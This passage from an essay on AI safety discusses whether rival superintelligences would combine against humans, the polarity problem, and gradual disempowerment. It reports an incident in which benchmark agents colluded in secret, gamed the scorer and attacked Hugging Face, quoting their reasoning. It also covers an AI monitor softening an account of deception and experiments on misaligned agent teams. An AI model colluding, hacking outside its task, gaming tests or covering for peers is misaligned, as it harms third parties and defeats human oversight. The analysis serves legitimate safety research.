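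People couldn't take part in such deals. Nobody can read a human brain like a program, so a person couldn't prove to an AI that they would keep a promise. People also can't tell whether an AI will keep its promises by looking at the billions of numbers in its network. Yudkowsky added that if they could, they wouldn't need to set AIs against each other, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate. An AI could teach people how to verify its promises, but it would gain little by adding another party to the deal, and people might not be able to tell a real method from a trick.

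No one has shown that AIs could do this either. The proof would have to cover an enormous network that nobody designed to be understood. An AI would also need to know that the program it had examined was the one that would act, because its partner could show it a harmless copy. Superintelligences may overcome both problems, but this may matter less if people have already built Drexler's defences. If a weaker AI that people already trusted found the method first, people could use the method to check the stronger ones.

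### Rivals who combine against the weak

In 2023 another alignment researcher argued that AIs could leave people out of their deals without any new technology, because powerful parties who hate each other already work together against weaker ones. Oligarchs who fear one another exploit the same population, and colonial powers that had long fought each other enslaved the same peoples. The researcher attributed this to the powerful talking to each other faster and more often than they talk to the weak, which gives them more chances to improve a deal in their own favour.

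To illustrate this, the researcher imagined a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations want. The nations hate each other, so the tribesman secretly offers to help each one trap the other. Both seriously consider it. But their envoys meet many times between their visits to the tribe, and one of them hints at the offer to win a point in an unrelated negotiation. The other nation becomes suspicious, which makes a trap less likely to work, and then proposes a deal that the tribe can't match. The two nations end up sharing the land, though neither ever trusted or liked the other.

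European powers did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African ruler present. They remained rivals and were at war with each other thirty years later. A bloc of AIs might be just as divided and still take everything people had.

But weaker parties sometimes did profit from such rivalries. Siam, now Thailand, gave up a great deal of territory but kept its independence between the British and French empires, partly because both found a state between them useful. In North America, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, played Britain and France off against each other for decades, but lost much of their bargaining power when Britain drove France out. Siam and the Haudenosaunee both had something the larger powers wanted and could not easily take, while people might have nothing like that to offer a superintelligence.

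Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, argued the contrary to Yudkowsky on Twitter, saying that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers cannot casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said that they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said that building even one AI like that is the alignment problem. Without one, he expected "a balance of power among them, but not with us in it".

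Law often does protect the weak from the strong. A pensioner can sue a bank and win, because the state will enforce the judgment and most of its officials accept that they should. AIs might also want laws to protect them from each other, and a weaker AI might worry that a rule letting the strong rob people could be used against it next. This would give people some protection even from AIs that didn't care about them. But the colonial powers respected each other's property while taking it from the people they colonized. AIs could easily draw a similar line, since it's usually clear who is human.

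D'Angelo also questioned why a bloc of AIs would want to kill people. The AIs might want to prevent anyone from building a rival, but this needn't involve killing everybody. Someone who finds an ant in the house may kill it, but doesn't go outside to hunt for the rest. Others in the discussion replied that if one side is strong enough, killing its opponents may be the easiest way to stop them. Even if D'Angelo is right, people would survive only because the AIs had no reason to kill them, not because of the balance of power.

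### The polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that people would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely each outcome is. To compare the two outcomes, they imagine that every new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

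Suppose that twenty AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The probability that all of them are misaligned is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the probability that at least one is aligned is about 88 per cent. On average, however, only two will be aligned. The table shows how the probability of having enough aligned AIs changes with the number that people need.

| Aligned AIs needed out of twenty | One AI, or twenty identical copies | Twenty independent AIs |
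|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 88% |
| At least five | 10% | 4% |
| A majority | 10% | Less than 0.0001% |

Having twenty independent AIs is far better than having one if only one of them needs to be aligned, but worse if at least a quarter of them do.

One aligned AI might be enough to expose a plot, but only if it found out about the plot and people believed it over the other nineteen. Logical handshakes would make it easier for the conspirators to identify and exclude the AI that was likely to inform on them.

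One aligned AI probably couldn't defeat nineteen others, but it might be able to bargain with them. Keeping people alive and comfortable would take very little of a galaxy's resources, so the others might agree to it to avoid a fight. Such a deal would help people because one party would represent them. The aligned AI would do best to demand a guaranteed share. If it merged its goals with the others' instead, the side with more weight could get everything, as in Ngo's cake example. And if the nineteen could destroy it easily, they would have little reason to offer it anything.

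The figure of 88 per cent also depends on the systems being independent. Twenty copies of one model are all aligned or all misaligned, at least to begin with, so they offer no better chance of an aligned system than one copy does. Many copies are likely, because training a model costs far more than running it, and most organisations will therefore use an existing model. Those that do train their own are likely to imitate methods that have already worked. If developers use one generation of AI to build the next, its faults may also spread to its successors. If four companies each supply five copies of their own model, the chance that at least one model is aligned falls to 34 per cent, and it is lower still if all four companies used the same flawed method.

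These arguments can go too far. Companies adapt the same model to different jobs, which may affect how well aligned each version is. Copies can also come into conflict, for instance if each wants to be in charge. And as long as nobody knows how to align an AI, developers may keep trying new methods, which would produce more varied AIs.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that variety can make alignment harder, because a method that aligns one kind of AI may not work on another. Even if variety halved each AI's chance of being aligned, from 10 to 5 per cent, twenty independent AIs would still have a 64 per cent chance of including an aligned one. Variety would therefore be worthwhile if one aligned AI was enough.

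### What if the AIs make peace?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume for most of their argument that AIs don't bargain with each other. In their simplest model, the first AI wins if its attack takes less time than the second AI needs to catch up and prepare its defence. Suppose the second AI is about 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, while an attack takes 30 days. The second AI will almost certainly be ready in time. If it is 60 days behind and an attack takes only 6 days, it almost certainly won't be. When there are more AIs, and none is sure whether it is ahead, each has more reason to defend itself and less reason to attack.

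Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why AIs might fight rather than negotiate. War is destructive, so both sides would usually do better to settle on the outcome they expect without fighting. Fearon argued that rational opponents may still fight if each has private information it has reason to misrepresent, such as its strength, or if they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold for superintelligences. For example, a weaker AI would gain nothing by making concessions if the stronger one could still attack it afterwards.

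Logical handshakes would remove both obstacles, because each AI could check the other's strength and intentions. Many superintelligences might then coexist under an agreement that left people out. If they couldn't make peace, a long war between them could kill everyone even if none of them was hostile to humanity, a danger Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. Rivalry would protect people only if the AIs distrusted each other enough not to unite but not so much that they fought.

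### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence of how readily present-day AI agents combine. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

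The agents seem mainly to have been trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that couldn't be completed as intended, so they looked for information about how the automatic scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. Two-thirds were also seeking login details or computing resources that the group could share, and 21 were trying to help their peers or strengthen the group. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but they suggest that the agents were trying to get a better score rather than gain power over people.

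Drexler's plan relies partly on conspirators having reasons not to cooperate with each other. METR saw little sign of such reasons affecting how agents behaved. Agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail so that the rest could learn from the result, and one of these agents reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

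These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many of the volunteers had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One that still had plenty of time hesitated, then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." More importantly, the agents were not rivals, since one agent's success took nothing from another and a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. The incident therefore doesn't show whether AIs that could gain by betraying each other would cooperate.

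Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One decided the activity was malicious and took no part, but the attack continued and OpenAI remained unaware of it. An aligned AI in a group of conspirators would help people only if it did more than refuse to join.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest were instances of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. In the polarity example, the 700 attackers would count as two AIs at most. Anyone who counted them as 700 independent members of an ecosystem would have greatly overestimated how well they would check each other. A multi-scale framing is useful here even without a balance of power, because it includes the question of when many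 agents have begun to act as one. Tomašev and colleagues' warning sign, a set of agents in lasting and heavy communication, would have fitted this group well.

The agents' similarity also seems to have helped them communicate. METR noticed that they often understood messages that appeared to leave out essential context, perhaps because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. The human investigators found the same messages hard to interpret. This is a small example of the advantage in the story of the two colonising nations.

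Since the records were too long for people to read, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although instances of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose reasoning it was reading, and in one case its account made a plainly deceptive act sound less serious. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. People who rely on one AI to watch another will face the same difficulty, and it will be worse if both AIs are much more capable than the people relying on them.

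Still, these agents were far from superintelligent. Some overwrote each other's work, and the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that OpenAI had never switched on. At least one impersonated another by accident, and some then began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature proves who sent a message but not that the sender will do what it promises, so signing messages fell far short of a logical handshake.

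The agents' readiness to cooperate may also have come from their training. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some situations, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour. If it did, different training might make agents less willing to help each other. METR also mentions reports of other companies' agents setting up unauthorised message boards, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. But conspiring with a rival company's agents against both their makers would be a much larger step, and the July incident did not test whether agents would take it.

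In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. That could happen if most AIs are copies of a few models, because copies that understood their position could all wait until they were strong enough to win, and people would never see a smaller attempt fail. If capabilities grow as continuously as Kulveit expects, AIs that are still bad at deception may provide more warnings. The July agents made little effort to hide from people. METR found that when they talked about altering their records, the aim was to fool the scorer, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read.

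## Gradual disempowerment without a decisive system

The agents that attacked Hugging Face conspired and broke rules. People could also lose control of their societies without any AI conspiring, seeking power or getting far ahead of the others. Plex made a brief version of this argument to Tang, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets it out in full. If the argument is right, alignment researchers have to study firms, states and cultures even if no decisive system ever appears.

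### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible cause matters more: these systems have always needed people to run. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what other firms sell. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruined its followers usually died out with them.

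AI that does this work better and more cheaply removes the need for people. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that insists on human officers may fear a rival that doesn't. People might stay rich for a long time while they control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford food.

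### A state that no longer taxes wages

Some invented numbers show how this could happen to a state. Suppose it collects 100 a year, 80 from taxes on people's wages and spending and 20 from company profits. If it treats people so badly that a quarter of them emigrate, strike or work off the books, it loses 20. Then AI takes over most work, and the state collects 90 from the companies that own the AI and 10 from people. If a quarter of people respond the same way now, it loses only 2.5. Schools, which used to pay for themselves partly through the taxes of educated workers, are now mostly an expense.

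The government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend for money on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it corrects the economy by relying on a state that has less and less reason to care about them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that many citizens would feel forced to become something like full-time activists, since they could only get richer by winning a larger payment for their group.

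People could still vote, but the companies that pay 90 per cent of the taxes could lobby against them, AI-made media could influence what they wanted, and AI police could stop a protest before it grew. As each system becomes less responsive to people, it becomes harder for them to use the other systems to correct it.

The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But it still taxes wages and staffs its ministries and army with Norwegians. No state has ever been able to do without its citizens' money, work and obedience all at once, so nobody knows whether elections alone would protect citizens in such a state.

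### Groups of aligned agents

The argument assumes that an organisation can harm people even if each AI in it behaves well. Two experiments from 2026 tested a similar claim.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams of agents that used the same model. Ten tasks asked for a consultant's proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a regional bank wants to grow its profits, as the lender Countrywide had done by discriminating against some borrowers. The other two were programming tasks. One was to recommend news articles when false ones attract more views, and the other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

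An AI judge scored the proposals on ethics, using principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams served the client's business goals better than single agents did but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a 1-to-7 scale. Single agents sometimes refused the job and received a perfect ethics score for it, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

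The agents' messages suggest why. Those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Others raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one programming run, an agent wrote a balanced algorithm but later approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

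| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two settings. In the third, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed the same size. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap in two of OpenAI's models, though one of them scored low on ethics even when working alone. Better training of individual agents can therefore carry over to teams, but developers can't rely on this.

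The other experiment examined conformity. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave each copy one of two opinions, A or B. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought and asked for its own view. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and found that one formula described the chance of an agent choosing A in almost every case:

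P(A) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here *m* runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A. The agent's own leaning towards A is *h*, and *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

With illustrative values of *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a slight leaning towards A, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60 per cent of the time, so the group moves towards A. If 48 of the 50 agents already hold B, an agent chooses A only 4 per cent of the time, and the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. With a stronger leaning of *h* = 0.6, the agent chooses A 22 per cent of the time, which is enough for A to recover and win.

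Real models behaved in both ways. Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B came to prefer "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification" when they began evenly split. When 45 of the 50 agents began on the other side, almost every group stayed on that side. Groups of the same model always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 agents with fixed positions to a group of 50. The group switched sides on the gender question and did not switch back after the 35 agents left.

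In this experiment, "aligned" means only that an agent holds its usual opinion. The agents also had no memory and couldn't give each other reasons, so an agent with a good argument had no way to persuade the rest. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, reviews both studies and two others and concludes that alignment "does not compose", meaning a group doesn't inherit it from its members. But Großmann acknowledges that none of the four studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but they leave open whether a group of perfectly aligned agents could go wrong.

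*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which AIs acting for a charity, two governments and a transport company have to organise medical aid together after an earthquake. The governments want their own citizens treated first, and the company wants low costs. If each AI serves its client faithfully, the people who most need help may still not get it. Human negotiators would have the same problem, so the example doesn't show that AI makes it worse. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a human negotiator can refuse a cruel instruction, and that AI may remove such people from the process.

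### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a largely sympathetic critique of the paper, argues that most people could lose power but probably not everyone would. Somebody will own the AIs and receive what they earn. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If developers have solved alignment, truthful AI advisers will warn these people of any threat to their position, and they would then have the means and a strong motive to protect themselves. The critic therefore expects a small human elite to end up with power, and guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as every human losing power to aligned AI.

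Most people would have little reason to find this comforting, since they would be outside the elite. But it affects what they should try to prevent, because laws against monopolies and coups would be more useful if the danger came from human owners.

Kulveit replied, in what he called a "very rough response", that the critic should specify whom the AIs are aligned to. He expects a government's AIs to serve the government as an institution, and thinks the people at the top of large institutions are often more like servants than masters. His example is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could spend the money its predecessors collected, but today's king has almost no say in how the money is spent. Another reader objected that kings did not lose this power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown, so the history looks more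 like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss of power.

The critic proposed that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone capital and let them spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't need a new government payment every year. Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Someone replying on his behalf added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The paper also cites Millidge's example of English landowners, who had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

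Good advice might not save the elite either. One of the paper's authors imagined a leader who accepts a deal for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI takes over. Leaders who take such a deal gain an immediate advantage, which puts pressure on more careful leaders to do the same. The critic also tried to make the best case for the paper by imagining a world where about twenty AI companies compete and people adopt ideologies that excuse whatever helps them keep up. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely.

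Another part of the critique is that a gradual problem leaves time for a response. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a stronger version of this point, arguing that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main cause of social change and show societies sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, though history is full of conflict and sudden reversals. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before such AI exists.

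Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, revolution and regulation, so Jedlička overstates in saying that they consider only feedback that makes matters worse. They argue that AI would weaken all three, but say much less about what people might do before that happens. A general strike against automation would be powerful while the economy still needed workers but useless afterwards, so much depends on whether people recognise the danger early. They would also have to act in many countries at once. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AIs may own or decide, but warn that if only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power.

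### If a decisive system comes first

A critic who expects a decisive system can accept all of this and still think it unimportant. If a misaligned system takes over soon, how states would later have raised taxes will hardly matter. An aligned system would be unusually well placed to repair any damage already done, and might do so. Firms and states hand over control because they fear falling behind their rivals, and a good singleton could end that competition. Kulveit's ecosystem and Tang's communities rely on many independent powers to keep people safe, but in gradual disempowerment, competition between such powers is part of the danger.

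Gradual disempowerment might happen before any system becomes decisive. This reply depends on a slow takeoff, because AI would have to replace most workers, officials and soldiers before any system could overrule the others. If takeoff lasted a few months, most people might still have their jobs when it ended. One of the paper's authors agreed on LessWrong that faster progress would be a good objection to the scenario's plausibility. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a favourable review, also expects that other disasters could come sooner, but considers gradual disempowerment a major problem if humanity survives them.

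Competition will also affect who builds the first decisive system and how carefully they do it. This reply doesn't depend on a slow takeoff, since companies and states are already racing. A developer three months ahead of its rivals would lose its lead if it spent six months on extra safety tests, unless the rivals also waited. Another of the paper's authors wrote that much of their interest in gradual disempowerment came from believing that it makes a takeover more likely, much as a race does, and admitted that the paper had not explained this connection well.

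A slower takeoff would give these pressures more time to grow. In the earlier example, a safety rule that cut AI companies' profits by a fifth would cost the state 18 of its 100 in revenue. Before automation, it would have cost at most 4, so it would have been easier to pass. Public opinion could also change. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud discussed why alignment might become unpopular. He had told 80,000 Hours that the resources needed to support one human might run millions of virtual beings who seemed more deserving, and people could come to see keeping humans alive as wasteful. A decisive system built in such a society might faithfully adopt that view.

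Someone must decide whose interests even a well-made AI system should serve, however quickly it arrives. In one scenario, a government builds a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want it to promote world peace and others want it to put their own country first, so they give it a confused mix of both goals, and factions then compete to rewrite its instructions. The AI ends up mostly helping one group grow more powerful. If it were decisive, nobody outside that group could correct the result. This is the problem of divided principals on the scale of a country, and a fast takeoff would leave less time to settle it.

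Kulveit conceded that his argument would fail if "aligned" meant that an AI did what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. A decisive system of that kind could give people back their influence, or look after them even if they had none. But the company or state that built it would first have to choose to make it serve everyone, including people whose work and consent the builder no longer needed.
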